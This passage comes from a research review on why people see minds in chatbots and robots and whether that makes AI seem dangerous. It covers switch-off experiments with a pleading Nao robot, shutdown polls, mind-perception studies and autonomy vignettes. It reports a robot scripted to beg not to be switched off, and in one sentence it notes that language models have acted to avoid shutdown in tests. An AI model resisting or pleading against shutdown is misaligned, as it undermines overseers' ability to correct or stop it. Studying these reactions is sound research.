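The groups contained only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues urge great care with the results. They timed participants from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off", which included any time spent listening to the robot beg. People may also have waited out of politeness, or to hear what it would say next. Because the robot begged in every condition, the experiment can't show whether begging made any difference.

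Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested this in a later experiment in Germany, *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* They had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week of activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot was chatty with half of them, mentioning that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and businesslike with the rest. Then a voice on a loudspeaker told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of each group, an experimenter in another room made the robot cry out, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and add that it was scared it would not get light again.

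Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large, even in a small study. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference to the decision.

Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who had left the robot on why they had done so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because of its fear. Six did not want to act against its will, including a 20-year-old woman who wrote, "Because Nao said he does not want to be switched off". Three said they had simply been given a choice, two were curious whether the robot would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

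The plea expressed both a fear and a wish, and the two most common reasons correspond to the two. The experiment therefore can't show which of them persuaded people, or whether a robot that calmly asked to finish its work would have persuaded anyone. Only six of the 43 people who heard the plea mentioned the robot's will. Some of those six may just have been polite because the robot said "please", without concluding that a robot can want anything.

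The other 30 switched it off anyway, and their reasons are just as hard to infer. They may have thought the plea was a recording, or believed it was sincere but not cared much. Some probably felt they were supposed to press the button. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), participants rated how the loudspeaker announcement had sounded at 2.9 on average. In Bartneck's experiment, the announcement was an instruction, and everybody followed it.

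People who did switch Nao off took an average of 10.0 seconds if it had pleaded and 4.7 seconds if it had not. They hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds, when a businesslike robot suddenly pleaded, compared with 6.2 seconds when a chatty one did. Horstmann and colleagues attribute this to surprise, because the plea did not fit people's impression of the robot. They also found that technology enthusiasts were slower to switch off a pleading robot, and suggest that they were curious about what it would do next. If that is right, hesitation is a poor measure of how alive a robot seems, which also weakens the main conclusion of the 2007 study. Participants with very negative attitudes towards robots took about the same time whether or not it pleaded.

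More recent work has also focused on robots. *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people interpreted even a robot's standard turn-off action in dramatically negative terms. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to do what the robot asked, and those with negative attitudes were more likely to turn it off, much as in the German study.

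Nobody seems to have published an equivalent experiment with a chatbot, and it is hard to guess how one would turn out. Nao had a body, and participants who held down its button could watch it stop. Closing a chat window has no such visible effect, and the same model goes on answering other people. But a chatbot could argue at length for being left on and reply to whatever the user said. Researchers could also easily have one version write that it is scared and another that it has not finished its task, which would separate the two kinds of survival drive, something the robot studies did not do.

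### Polls about shutdown

The closest thing to a direct question is in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. For each ability on a list, respondents said whether AI already has it, will gain it within some number of years, or never will. Fewer than half said that AI can already act to prevent itself from being shut down. The rest were not necessarily sceptics, since they could also choose a future date or "not sure".

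The question was about what AI can do, not what it wants. A laptop that installs updates before it turns off is, in a sense, preventing its own shutdown, but its owner does not conclude that it is afraid. A respondent could agree that AI can resist shutdown because she imagines a frightened machine, a cunning one, or a badly written program, and her answer would be the same in each case.

The same survey found that 64 percent of people considered "systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways" a good reason not to develop AI as capable as human experts. This doesn't show that most Americans think AI has goals, because respondents had just read a description of such AI as able to "independently pursue complex goals". The description was also of a future system, not today's chatbots.

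Two other polls bear less directly on whether people think AI has a will. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by another advocacy group, reports that voters of both parties and all ages want the most powerful AI built only if people can shut it down. People can want that without believing that AI would object to being shut down. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 63 percent of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, but people can lose control of something that has no will, such as a car. In the same poll, 61 percent thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24 percent must have said that both were likely. This suggests that some respondents will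 call almost any prediction about AI likely.

In tests, advanced language models have repeatedly acted to avoid being shut down. According to the research reviewed in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), this behavior results from pursuing tasks that a model cannot complete once it is off, and is not a sign of self-awareness. News of such tests could lead people to think that chatbots want to survive, but no survey appears to have measured this effect, for example by asking the same question before and after a widely reported test, or by showing the news to a random half of respondents.

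Films could also have given people the idea long before there were any tests to report. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans what they first associate with AI, 8 percent gave answers about robots or science fiction, including mentions of *The Terminator* and *2001*. That group is small, but a first association is a weak guide to what someone believes. A person who thinks first of ChatGPT may still have seen a film about a computer that tries to stop people from switching it off.

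## What makes people see more or less of a mind in a chatbot?

People can rate the same chatbot very differently on the same slider. Some of the difference comes from what the chatbot has written to them, some from what they have heard about it, and some from the people themselves. Researchers can test the effects of chatbot replies and videos by randomly assigning which ones people see. The evidence about personal differences is weaker because researchers can't assign traits such as age or religion.

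### What the chatbot writes

In *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) looked for the features of a chatbot's writing that make the chatbot seem conscious. They took 99 passages from 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotion, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and having a point of view. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew an AI had written the passages, rated each one from 1 to 5 for how conscious the AI seemed.

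The researchers analysed each participant separately, because an average can hide opposite reactions. For each person, a regression estimated how the ratings changed with each feature while holding the other seven constant. The eight features predicted the ratings of 82 participants better than chance. Self-reflection made a significant difference for 39 of them and expressed emotion for 35, and both mostly raised ratings. Knowledge also made a significant difference for 39, but it mostly lowered ratings. The other 41 participants may have judged by something else, or given nearly every passage the same rating, as someone certain that no AI is conscious would do.

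Empathy had no clear effect. Claude seemed more conscious when it described feelings of its own, but not when it recognised the user's.

The result for self-reflection is less surprising given that the researchers defined the feature as recognising oneself as a distinct entity and reflecting on internal states. A passage about internal states will sound more like the work of something that has them. The result for knowledge is more informative. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out that it seems to contradict theories in which competence makes a thing more humanlike. One explanation is that people already expect computers to store facts, so an accurate paragraph about volcanoes reminds them of a search engine.

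In the American slider survey of 2024, people who rated ChatGPT higher for intellect also tended to rate it higher for consciousness, so Kang's team probably went too far in concluding that people treat the two as separate dimensions. The findings themselves are compatible, because Kang's team compared passages, while the survey compared people. Someone impressed by ChatGPT's reasoning may think it a little conscious and still find its lists of facts mechanical.

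The researchers grouped the 82 participants by what influenced their ratings and found seven clusters. Fluency, which covered metaphors, humor and casual speech, lowered ratings in one cluster and raised them in another. Some readers may take a good joke as a sign of a mind and others as skilled imitation, but the study didn't ask people for their reasons. The remaining clusters each responded mainly to one feature, such as unexpected ideas, strong opinions or emotion. A developer who wanted a chatbot to seem less conscious would therefore struggle to find a style that worked on everyone.

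Chatbots judge the passages much more uniformly than people do. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, had nine language models rate the same 99 passages, 30 times each. Of the 270 sets of ratings, 268 most resembled the human cluster that gave the most weight to self-reflection. This suggests that someone who asks several chatbots whether another chatbot is conscious will get a narrower range of answers than someone who asks several people.

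The same model, Claude, wrote all 99 passages. Whether Claude is conscious presumably did not change between a passage about volcanoes and one about loneliness, so the changes in people's ratings are evidence about their judgment, not about Claude. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) makes this argument more generally.

In *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, Chiarella, Laurenzi and colleagues (2026) propose that people readily credit something with feelings if it shows language and self-reflection, and less readily if it doesn't. This would explain why people overestimate chatbots and underestimate animals. Kang's result for self-reflection fits this idea. Fluency should have the same effect, but it divided people instead. The comparison with animals is harder to defend, because participants in the study by Ladak's team rated an ant, which has no language,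 as far more capable of feeling than any of the 14 AI systems.

Ordinary users do see chatbots write about their own minds. *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, in Scientific American, reports that dozens of ChatGPT users contacted its author in early 2025 to ask whether the chatbot was conscious, because it had claimed to be "waking up". How often such claims appear depends partly on the user, so two people can get quite different evidence from the same chatbot. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 prompts to draw humanlike behavior out of OpenAI's models. Direct questions about inner states often produced a disclaimer about not having feelings, so the team also tried indirect questions and role-play.

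After rating all 99 passages, Kang's participants gave an overall judgment of how likely it was that Claude 3 Opus was conscious. Only 9 percent chose the lowest of the five answers, and 46 percent chose one of the top two. Americans had been much more sceptical about ChatGPT. Differences in scales and samples may explain some of the gap, but reading so many passages may also have changed participants' minds. They weren't asked for this judgment beforehand, so any change can't be measured.

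*Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2026) studied the effect of exposure directly, in four experiments with models including ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude. Some participants read short examples of a chatbot's responses, and others chatted with it live. Even brief exposure raised ratings of agency and, in some experiments, of experience, according to one researcher's own summary, *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (QOSHE, 2026).

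Reading examples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting. The researchers think this is because many of the people who chatted asked factual questions, whereas the examples showed humor and creativity. This explanation fits the finding from Korea that displays of knowledge make a chatbot seem less conscious.

Part of the rise may not be specific to chatbots. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024), by the same three researchers, found that people who read a language model's responses also rated their own minds higher on agency and experience, and thought these capacities less unique to humans. If exposure makes people rate minds higher in general, a higher rating for the chatbot is weaker evidence that they have changed their opinion of it.

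### What people are told

Most people have heard about chatbots from companies, journalists and friends. Chen and colleagues tested the effects of such messages with three videos, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's stances. The machine video (the physical stance) explained how an LLM predicts the next word, with the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". The tool video (the design stance) covered uses such as summarising text and gave tips for phrasing requests. In the companion video (the intentional stance), the narrator compared talking to an LLM with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you", and called LLMs "social and intelligent beings". All three videos had the same narrator, similar introductions and conclusions, and a section on how LLMs learn from data.

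In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of the videos or no video, with just under 120 in each group. Everyone then rated LLMs on the list of 40 capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). A factor analysis sorted the capacities into three categories, which Chen and colleagues called cognitive, emotional and physiological.

| Capacities | Companion video | Other three groups |
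|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions and being self-aware | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, meaning bodily states | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Average of the three categories | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The confidence intervals imply an effect size (Cohen's d) of roughly 0.4 for the overall average, meaning the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. An effect size of about 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large. An effect of 0.4 is respectable for a five-minute video, but even the people who had just been told that LLMs truly care rated the emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

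Chen and colleagues' "emotional" category also includes free will, intentions and beliefs. The companion video was entirely friendly, but it raised ratings in this category, which includes some capacities people might find worrying in an AI.

Some of the effect may come from participants doing what they were told. The researchers asked them to base their ratings on their prior experience and on what they had just learned from the video, so a person who privately disagreed with the narrator could still have repeated the message. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, so participants weren't just repeating its claims word for word. But someone who has just heard that LLMs are compassionate friends can easily guess how the researchers expect her to answer a question about happiness.

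The other two videos made practically no difference to mind attribution. People who saw no video averaged 2.44, and the published averages imply that those who saw the machine or tool video averaged about 2.39.

This is partly because ratings of emotional and physiological capacities were already close to 1, the bottom of the scale, and could not fall much further. But that can't explain the cognitive ratings, which averaged 4.47 and had plenty of room to fall.

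People may also have learned little new about LLMs from these videos. In the study by Ashktorab's team, most of the explanations people gave for their agency ratings already described chatbots as working mechanically. A video that presents an LLM as a computer program confirms what such people think, while one that presents it as a social being gives them a new idea.

The scripts suggest a third explanation, that the messages were not equally strong. The companion video made direct claims about minds, but the machine and tool videos never denied that LLMs think or feel. The machine video even said that a mechanism called attention helps an LLM "pay attention" to context, and paying attention was one of the 40 capacities. Since no video argued against seeing a mind in a chatbot, the experiment doesn't show that people ignore such messages. A fourth video stating that LLMs don't feel or want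 anything would have been a fairer test. Weaker messages in favor of seeing a mind may also have no effect. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) found that using a humanlike metaphor instead of a computational one in a news story had no effect on mind attribution.

The machine and tool videos did affect other opinions. People who saw either one were more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted than people who saw no video. Those who saw the machine video also felt more positive about LLMs (4.98 out of 7, compared with 4.48), so learning that a chatbot predicts words doesn't seem to make people like it less. Trust in an LLM's output was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), which had increased mind attribution the most. Only the difference in trust between those two groups was statistically reliable.

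In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect as before. Average ratings of cognitive capacities were lower than in the first study (5.22 versus 5.58 for the same ten items), while ratings of emotional capacities barely changed. They suggest the drop occurred because people had become more familiar with the technology. But it could also reflect a difference in recruitment, since the first study excluded people who rated their knowledge of AI as moderate or better, and the second excluded anyone who used LLMs more than twice a week.

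The second study also measured how much people relied on an LLM's answers. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with two options each. Before answering each one, they read a response from a fictitious system called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong. Half contradicted themselves, including both right and wrong ones. In one response, Theta correctly answered that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then said that the Jamaican government had banned all diving there.

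Participants gave the same answer as Theta 75 percent of the time, and the videos did not significantly change that figure. People agreed with 85 percent of the consistent responses and 62 percent of the inconsistent ones. The gap was significantly larger in the machine group, where the figures were 87 and 57 percent.

Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant. If so, people didn't need to see less of a mind in an LLM to become more vigilant, because the machine video had not lowered mind attribution. Learning that an LLM chooses each word by probability may simply make its mistakes easier to imagine. The vigilance didn't help participants with the quiz. They were right about 45 percent of the time whether or not a response contradicted itself, because the researchers had made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers. Outside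 the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign of an error, so the same caution would be more useful.

For each extra point that people gave LLMs on cognitive capacities, their odds of agreeing with Theta were about 18 percent higher. Ratings of emotional capacities had no clear link to reliance. The cognitive result is a correlation, so it may only mean that people who think LLMs are competent both rate them highly and follow their advice.

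### Who is judging

People who use chatbots more tend to see more of a mind in them. Colombatto and Fleming found this among Americans, Jacobs's team found it for prior exposure, and Kang's team found a correlation of 0.31 between how often people used chatbots and how likely they thought Claude was to be conscious. Frequency of use therefore seems to account for about a tenth of the variation in people's answers (0.31 squared), so many heavy users are sceptics. The link is also too weak to predict how groups will differ, since the Prolific users in the AIMS surveys had talked to AI more than the Ipsos sample but were more sceptical.

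In Kang's survey, people who knew more about LLMs also tended to see more consciousness in them, with a correlation of 0.34. Knowledge itself is probably not the cause. The machine video taught people how LLMs work but didn't change their ratings, and Dreksler's team found that the AI researchers they surveyed were more sceptical than the public about current systems. More likely, people who find chatbots fascinating read more about them and are also more willing to believe they are conscious.

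QOSHE reports that people with a stronger general tendency to anthropomorphise attributed more mind to chatbots. The earliest version of that research, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT* (2023), found that this tendency also changed how much exposure to ChatGPT affected people.

Loneliness seems to play a part, as Epley's theory predicts. Jacobs's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, found that loneliness predicted how much experience people attributed to LLMs, but not how much agency. The strength of this link depended on people's prior exposure to LLMs. The difference between experience and agency makes sense because a companion has to be able to care but doesn't need to be good at planning.

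We know much less about religion and age, apart from the small age differences in the Polish survey. Kang's team recorded age but reported no result for it, and only seven of the 123 participants were 50 or older. Chen and colleagues recorded both age and religion but used them only to describe the sample, which was 26 percent Protestant, 17 percent Catholic and 31 percent atheist or agnostic.

Religion could make people see either more or less of a mind in a chatbot. A person who believes that God gives souls only to humans has a reason to deny them to software. But Chiarella and colleagues argue that religious and philosophical traditions that separate the mind from the body make it easier to imagine a mind in something that has no body. These effects could offset each other in an average across all believers.

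### Does using a chatbot cause belief, or the reverse?

The correlation between using chatbots and believing they have minds has several possible explanations. Talking to a chatbot may persuade people that it has a mind. People who already suspect that chatbots have minds may talk to them more, since few people would confide in something they think is mindless. Or a third factor, such as loneliness or enthusiasm for technology, may increase both use and belief.

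Using a chatbot and believing it has a mind can also reinforce each other. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, partly because of how it discussed emotions and self-awareness. In one conversation, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. He framed the question around what he already believed, and the reply gave him more reason to believe it.

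To find out whether using chatbots makes people see more of a mind in them, researchers would have to assign use at random. They could recruit people who rarely use chatbots, measure their beliefs, and give a random half of them a free subscription and a reason to use it every day for a few months. The two halves should start out about equally lonely, enthusiastic and credulous. If the half with subscriptions later sees more of a mind in chatbots, use is the likely cause. Some people in the other half will start using chatbots anyway, but the researchers would still need to compare the groups as assigned. Comparing actual users with non-users would bring back the original problem, because people would again have chosen for themselves whether to use chatbots.

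To test the reverse effect, whether belief changes use, researchers would need to change people's beliefs first, perhaps with something like the companion video, and then record how much they use a chatbot over the following weeks. Surveying the same people repeatedly would be cheaper and would show whether use or belief usually rises first, but it could not rule out a third factor that affects both. For example, a divorce might make someone lonelier, and the loneliness might lead them first to use a chatbot more and later to see more of a mind in it.

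The second study by Chen and colleagues includes a small experiment of the first kind. Participants answered the questions with Theta and rated the ten capacities, and the order of these two tasks was random, so about half had just used an LLM's responses when they gave their ratings. Overall, the order made no significant difference. But among people who had seen the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated cognitive capacities lower (5.41, compared with 5.83), and there was a similar difference in the tool group. Both differences are within subgroups, and the one in the companion group was only just statistically significant, so they could be due to chance.

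If the effects are real, this kind of use made people see slightly less of a mind, the opposite of what the correlation would suggest. People in Jacobs's experiments saw more of a mind after exposure, but many of them had seen examples chosen to show what a chatbot can do, while Theta's users read eight short factual answers, half of which contradicted themselves. Neither experience is much like talking to a chatbot about one's marriage for months. A trial that gave people free subscriptions would therefore also need to record what they used them for, since asking trivia questions and confiding in a chatbot could change their beliefs in opposite directions.

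## Does seeing a mind in AI make people think it is more dangerous?

People think AI is slightly more dangerous if they see it as having goals of its own. In experiments, people who read that an AI acts independently become a little more worried that AI will harm people, while reading that it has feelings usually makes no difference. Surveys can give the opposite impression, as in the supplementary AIMS survey of summer 2023, where people who attributed more mind to LLMs tended to see less risk in AI. Both results can be right, because people who see a mind in chatbots also differ from others in how much they use, like and trust them.

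### An assistant called Corion

The most direct evidence comes from *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, for which Janet Pauketat and three colleagues ran four vignette experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults recruited through Prolific. In a vignette experiment, people are randomly assigned to read different descriptions and then answer the same questions, so the descriptions are the likely cause of any difference in the answers.

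Pauketat's team first ran pilot studies with another 374 people to find out what "autonomy" and "sentience" meant to them. Participants linked autonomy with free will, self-control and changing one's own goals. They linked sentience mainly with pleasure, pain and moods, but also with self-awareness and free will, so the two ideas overlapped before anyone had read about a particular AI.

In the first experiment, 254 people read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. About half read that Corion is autonomous and can turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, this Corion turned itself on, gave up its calculations and spent a long time reading about wind and heat. The others read about a Corion that stayed off until someone turned it on for a new calculation.

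Everyone then read that Corion had been having a good day until its boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. Participants rated Corion's mental capacities, then answered several sets of questions about AI in general. These included three statements about harm, such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people", which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

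People who read about the autonomous version of Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100, compared with 12 in the other group. The two groups' answers about harm differed much less, by about half a point on the seven-point scale (an effect size of 0.28).

The second experiment tested sentience in the same way, with 256 new people. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content for a long time, while the other version felt nothing. Perceived harm again rose by about half a point (effect size 0.32). Taken alone, these two experiments suggest that feelings worry people as much as autonomy does.

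But participants also inferred traits they hadn't been told about. Those who read only that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy 37 points higher than the comparison group did, and those who read only that it was autonomous rated its sentience 30 points higher. The worry in either experiment could therefore have come from believing Corion was sentient or from believing it was autonomous.

The third and fourth experiments therefore told every participant about both capacities. There were now four Corions: autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

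| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm (d) | Effect of sentience on perceived harm (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | n/a |
| 2 | 256 | n/a | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | about 0.24 | no significant effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | about 0.11 | no significant effect |

(The approximate figures are conversions from the published test statistics.)

Autonomy raised perceived harm every time, but in the largest experiment it accounted for only 0.3 percent of the variation in people's answers. That is an effect size of 0.11, which is hard to notice in practice. A random person who had read about an autonomous Corion would be more worried than a random person who had read about a non-autonomous one about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if autonomy made no difference.

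The effect also shrank as the experiments grew. Small samples give noisy estimates, so the early figures may have been partly due to chance. The wording may also have mattered, since the fourth experiment dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", which the researchers suspected of clashing with participants' own ideas. The average of the three estimates, weighted by sample size, is about 0.17. The last result was only just statistically significant, but all three estimates were in the same direction, which makes a small real effect more likely than none.

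Sentience is harder to interpret because it worried people in the second experiment but not in the later ones. Pauketat's team suggest that people who heard only about Corion's feelings assumed it was also autonomous, and that the assumed autonomy was what worried them. Participants in the later experiments knew whether Corion was autonomous, so they had less to assume.

The first two experiments give this idea some support. In the first, a 63-point increase in perceived autonomy went with an increase of about 0.48 in perceived harm. If perceived autonomy were all that mattered, the 37-point increase that people inferred in the second experiment should have raised perceived harm by about 0.28. The actual increase was about 0.53, so inferred autonomy would explain roughly half of it. The estimates are imprecise enough that the other half could be due to chance. The researchers also note that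 ChatGPT became famous before the third experiment, and news coverage may have changed what people associate with a sentient AI.

### A kind assistant with a bad boss

The Corion experiments may understate how much an AI's apparent mind can frighten people, partly because the harm questions were about AI in general. None of the main questionnaires included a question about whether Corion itself was dangerous. Participants may have found the autonomous Corion alarming without changing their view of AI as a whole.

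Corion was also fictional and pleasant. It used its freedom to read about the weather, and its feelings were pleasure and contentment. Then its boss treated it unfairly, which gave participants who thought it could suffer a reason to feel sorry for it. Sympathy might have offset some of their fear, mostly in the groups that read about a sentient Corion. We can therefore infer little from the sentience results about how people would react to an AI that resented its boss or dreaded being switched off.

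According to the paper's text, 114 people in the "neither" group of the fourth experiment failed the attention check and were left out, compared with between 9 and 22 in each of the other groups. If that were true, it would be a serious flaw, because the people remaining in each group would no longer be comparable.

The figure of 114 exclusions in the "neither" group is almost certainly a misprint for 14. The researchers recruited 1,530 people, lost 13 to a technical error and analysed 1,451, so they should have excluded 66, but the reported exclusions add up to 166. Changing 114 to 14 corrects the total. The four groups would then have started with between 365 and 396 people each, as one would expect from random assignment. With 114 exclusions, the "neither" group would have started with 496.

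A more serious limitation is that the participants all came from Prolific. When Pauketat and colleagues compared Prolific users with their census-balanced Ipsos sample in late 2024, the Prolific users felt less threatened by AI, by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale. The effect of autonomy in the fourth Corion experiment was about 0.2 points. So where Americans are recruited seems to matter more for their average level of worry than whether they have just read about an autonomous AI. Recruiting only from Prolific doesn't bias the comparison between the groups, but the effect of autonomy might be larger or smaller among people who know less about AI.

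### Robots that can disobey

An older experiment, *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), found a similar pattern with robots. American participants watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The experiment presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as only able to follow commands. It had 176 participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, according to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023), a review of research on the subject.

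People who had watched the supposedly autonomous robots saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to jobs, resources and safety (realistic threats) and to people's sense that humans are distinctive (identity threats). They also had more negative attitudes towards robots. Złotowski and colleagues found that both kinds of threat helped to explain why these attitudes were more negative, and that realistic threats were often the stronger explanation.

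This makes it less likely that the Corion result is specific to one invented assistant. It also shows that a few examples can change people's opinions of a whole category of machines. But the video experiment combined independence with disobedience, which a designer could separate. A robot that picks its own goals might still stop when told to, and a robot with no goals of its own might ignore commands because of a fault. Viewers may have minded the disobedience much more than the independence. The autonomous Corion abandoned its calculations, which is a little rebellious, but nobody had ordered it to continue. Varying goal-setting and obedience separately would show which of them people fear.

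Feelings may matter more when combined with intelligence. Kitchens and Meier (2025) studied how much people fear AI, and how much they think it threatens human existence, when it can think, feel or do both. According to Pauketat and colleagues' summary of the study, people found an AI with both capacities scarier than one with either alone.

This is hard to reconcile with the later Corion experiments. Every version of Corion could calculate and solve problems, so the sentient versions combined some thinking with feeling and should have been more worrying. In the third experiment, people perceived more harm from the version that was both autonomous and sentient than from the versions that were only sentient or neither, but not clearly more than from the version that was only autonomous. In the fourth, no two of the four groups differed reliably. The results may differ because the studies asked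 different questions. Asking how frightening an AI is invites a more emotional answer than asking whether AI may harm future generations.

People can also feel uneasy about a machine without judging it dangerous. Someone could find a chatbot's talk of loneliness creepy, for example, without seeing the chatbot as a threat. In one experiment that Pauketat's team describe, people found a complex AI eerie whether or not it had a humanlike body, but found a simple algorithm eerie only when it had one.

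When asked directly, 59 percent of the American public in the survey by Dreksler's team said that subjective experience would make AI more dangerous to humanity. The pilot studies for the Corion experiments suggest how this fits with the small or absent effects of sentience on perceived danger. People associate sentience with free will, so many of the 59 percent may have imagined an AI that both has feelings and does as it pleases. When the third and fourth Corion experiments told participants whether the AI could do as it pleased, whether it had feelings made no reliable difference to how dangerous they thought it was.

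### Seeing more mind and less risk

The negative correlation in the AIMS supplement does not show that seeing a mind in AI makes people less afraid of it, because people were not randomly assigned to see more or less of a mind. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may come to see more of a mind in it, and may also trust it, like it and find an AI catastrophe far-fetched. Someone who has never used one may think of it as a soulless program that will take his job. Differences like these could produce the correlation even if seeing a mind had no effect on fear.

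A correlation of this kind can even hide an effect in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 people use chatbots constantly and 100 never do, and that 80 of the users see a mind in chatbots, compared with 20 of the non-users. Suppose also that seeing a mind raises the share who fear AI from 30 to 40 percent among users and from 60 to 70 percent among non-users.

When users and non-users are combined, 46 of the 100 people who see a mind are afraid (32 users and 14 non-users), compared with 54 of the 100 who don't (6 users and 48 non-users). A pollster would find that people who see a mind are less likely to be afraid, even though in this example seeing a mind makes everyone more likely to be afraid. Random assignment avoids this problem.

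The AIMS data from late 2024 contain some evidence for such a common cause. Pauketat and colleagues ran regressions to explain why their Ipsos and Prolific samples gave different answers. The results imply that people who more often read or watched material about AI saw more of a mind in it and felt less threatened by it. This would make the correlation between mind attribution and fear more negative.

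However, people who are more familiar with AI do not always feel less threatened by it. The same regressions imply that people felt more threatened if they had had more of the listed experiences, which included talking to a robot or AI, discussing the subject with friends and reading a book about AI ethics. People already worried about AI may seek out such books and discussions, or the books may worry them. Either way, "familiarity" covers too many different things to be the whole explanation.

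Fear might also make people less willing to attribute a mind to AI. Pauketat's team mention earlier research on an "AI effect", in which people try to distinguish humans from advanced AI systems that share human attributes. Someone who feels threatened by a chatbot may find it reassuring to insist that it doesn't really think. Fearful people would then report seeing less of a mind in AI, which would produce a negative correlation between fear and attributing a mind even if attributing a mind had no effect on fear.

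However, Pauketat and colleagues found that between the 2021 and 2023 waves of AIMS, Americans came to see more mind in current AI and also to feel more threatened by it. This is consistent with the negative correlation in the 2023 supplement. The arrival of ChatGPT and news coverage of AI's dangers may have raised everybody's ratings of both, while the people who saw the most mind at any given time were still the least afraid. Because those events could explain both increases, the increases are poor evidence that one caused the other.

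It also matters which capacities people attribute to AI. Someone who rates an LLM's reasoning highly may just think it works well. That would explain why people who gave such ratings in the quiz by Chen and colleagues followed the system's answers more often. A general score for "mind" may therefore reflect a good deal of confidence in the technology. People with that confidence would tend to fear AI less, while those who suspect that it seeks power would tend to fear it more.

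### When one effect has two paths

Seeing human qualities in a chatbot may itself lead people to trust it, and that trust may make it seem safer. But seeing those qualities could also make it seem more dangerous, for example if people think it could deceive them. Whether they end up more or less worried depends on which effect is stronger.

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, provide data that can be split this way. They measured how humanlike a chatbot seemed, using four items from the Godspeed questionnaire, but did not ask whether it was conscious or had desires. The risk in their study was that users might lose money by following the chatbot's investment advice, so it shows an example of the mechanism but doesn't measure how dangerous people think AI is.

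The 1,256 participants asked an AI adviser how to invest their savings and received a recommendation. The adviser had eight versions, which differed in name ("David" or a bot number), image (a photo of a person or a picture of a computer) and writing style (friendly or machinelike). Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how humanlike the adviser seemed, how much they trusted its competence, how much they trusted its goodwill, and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation.

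Three numbers from the regressions show the two paths through competence:

1. For each extra point of humanlikeness, people's trust in the adviser's competence was 0.218 points higher.
2. For each extra point of trust in its competence, they rated the investment 0.320 points less risky.
3. Among people with the same trust in its competence, each extra point of humanlikeness went with 0.154 points more perceived risk.

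Multiplying the first two numbers gives the path through trust, 0.218 × −0.320, or about −0.070. Adding the direct path of 0.154 gives a total of 0.084. Overall, people who found the adviser more humanlike thought its advice was slightly riskier, even though they also trusted it more and trust was associated with feeling safer.

The total effect would have been negative if each point of trust had lowered perceived risk by more than about 0.71 points instead of 0.320. The path through trust would then have outweighed the direct one, and people who found the adviser more humanlike would have seen less risk. Something like this may be happening in the AIMS supplement. Seeing a mind in a chatbot could make people warier of what it might do, but also make them trust it enough to be less worried overall.

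The balance between these effects seems to have differed between groups in the study. For people who said they knew little about finance, the path through trust was −0.093 and the direct path was 0.042, which was too small to distinguish from zero. For people who said they knew a lot, the figures were −0.060 and 0.161. The sums are about −0.05 for novices and +0.10 for people who considered themselves knowledgeable. These sums leave out trust in the adviser's goodwill, which went with slightly more perceived risk. Including it would bring the novices' total close to zero. A humanlike manner still seems to have made the knowledgeable participants more wary, possibly because it made some of them think of salespeople.

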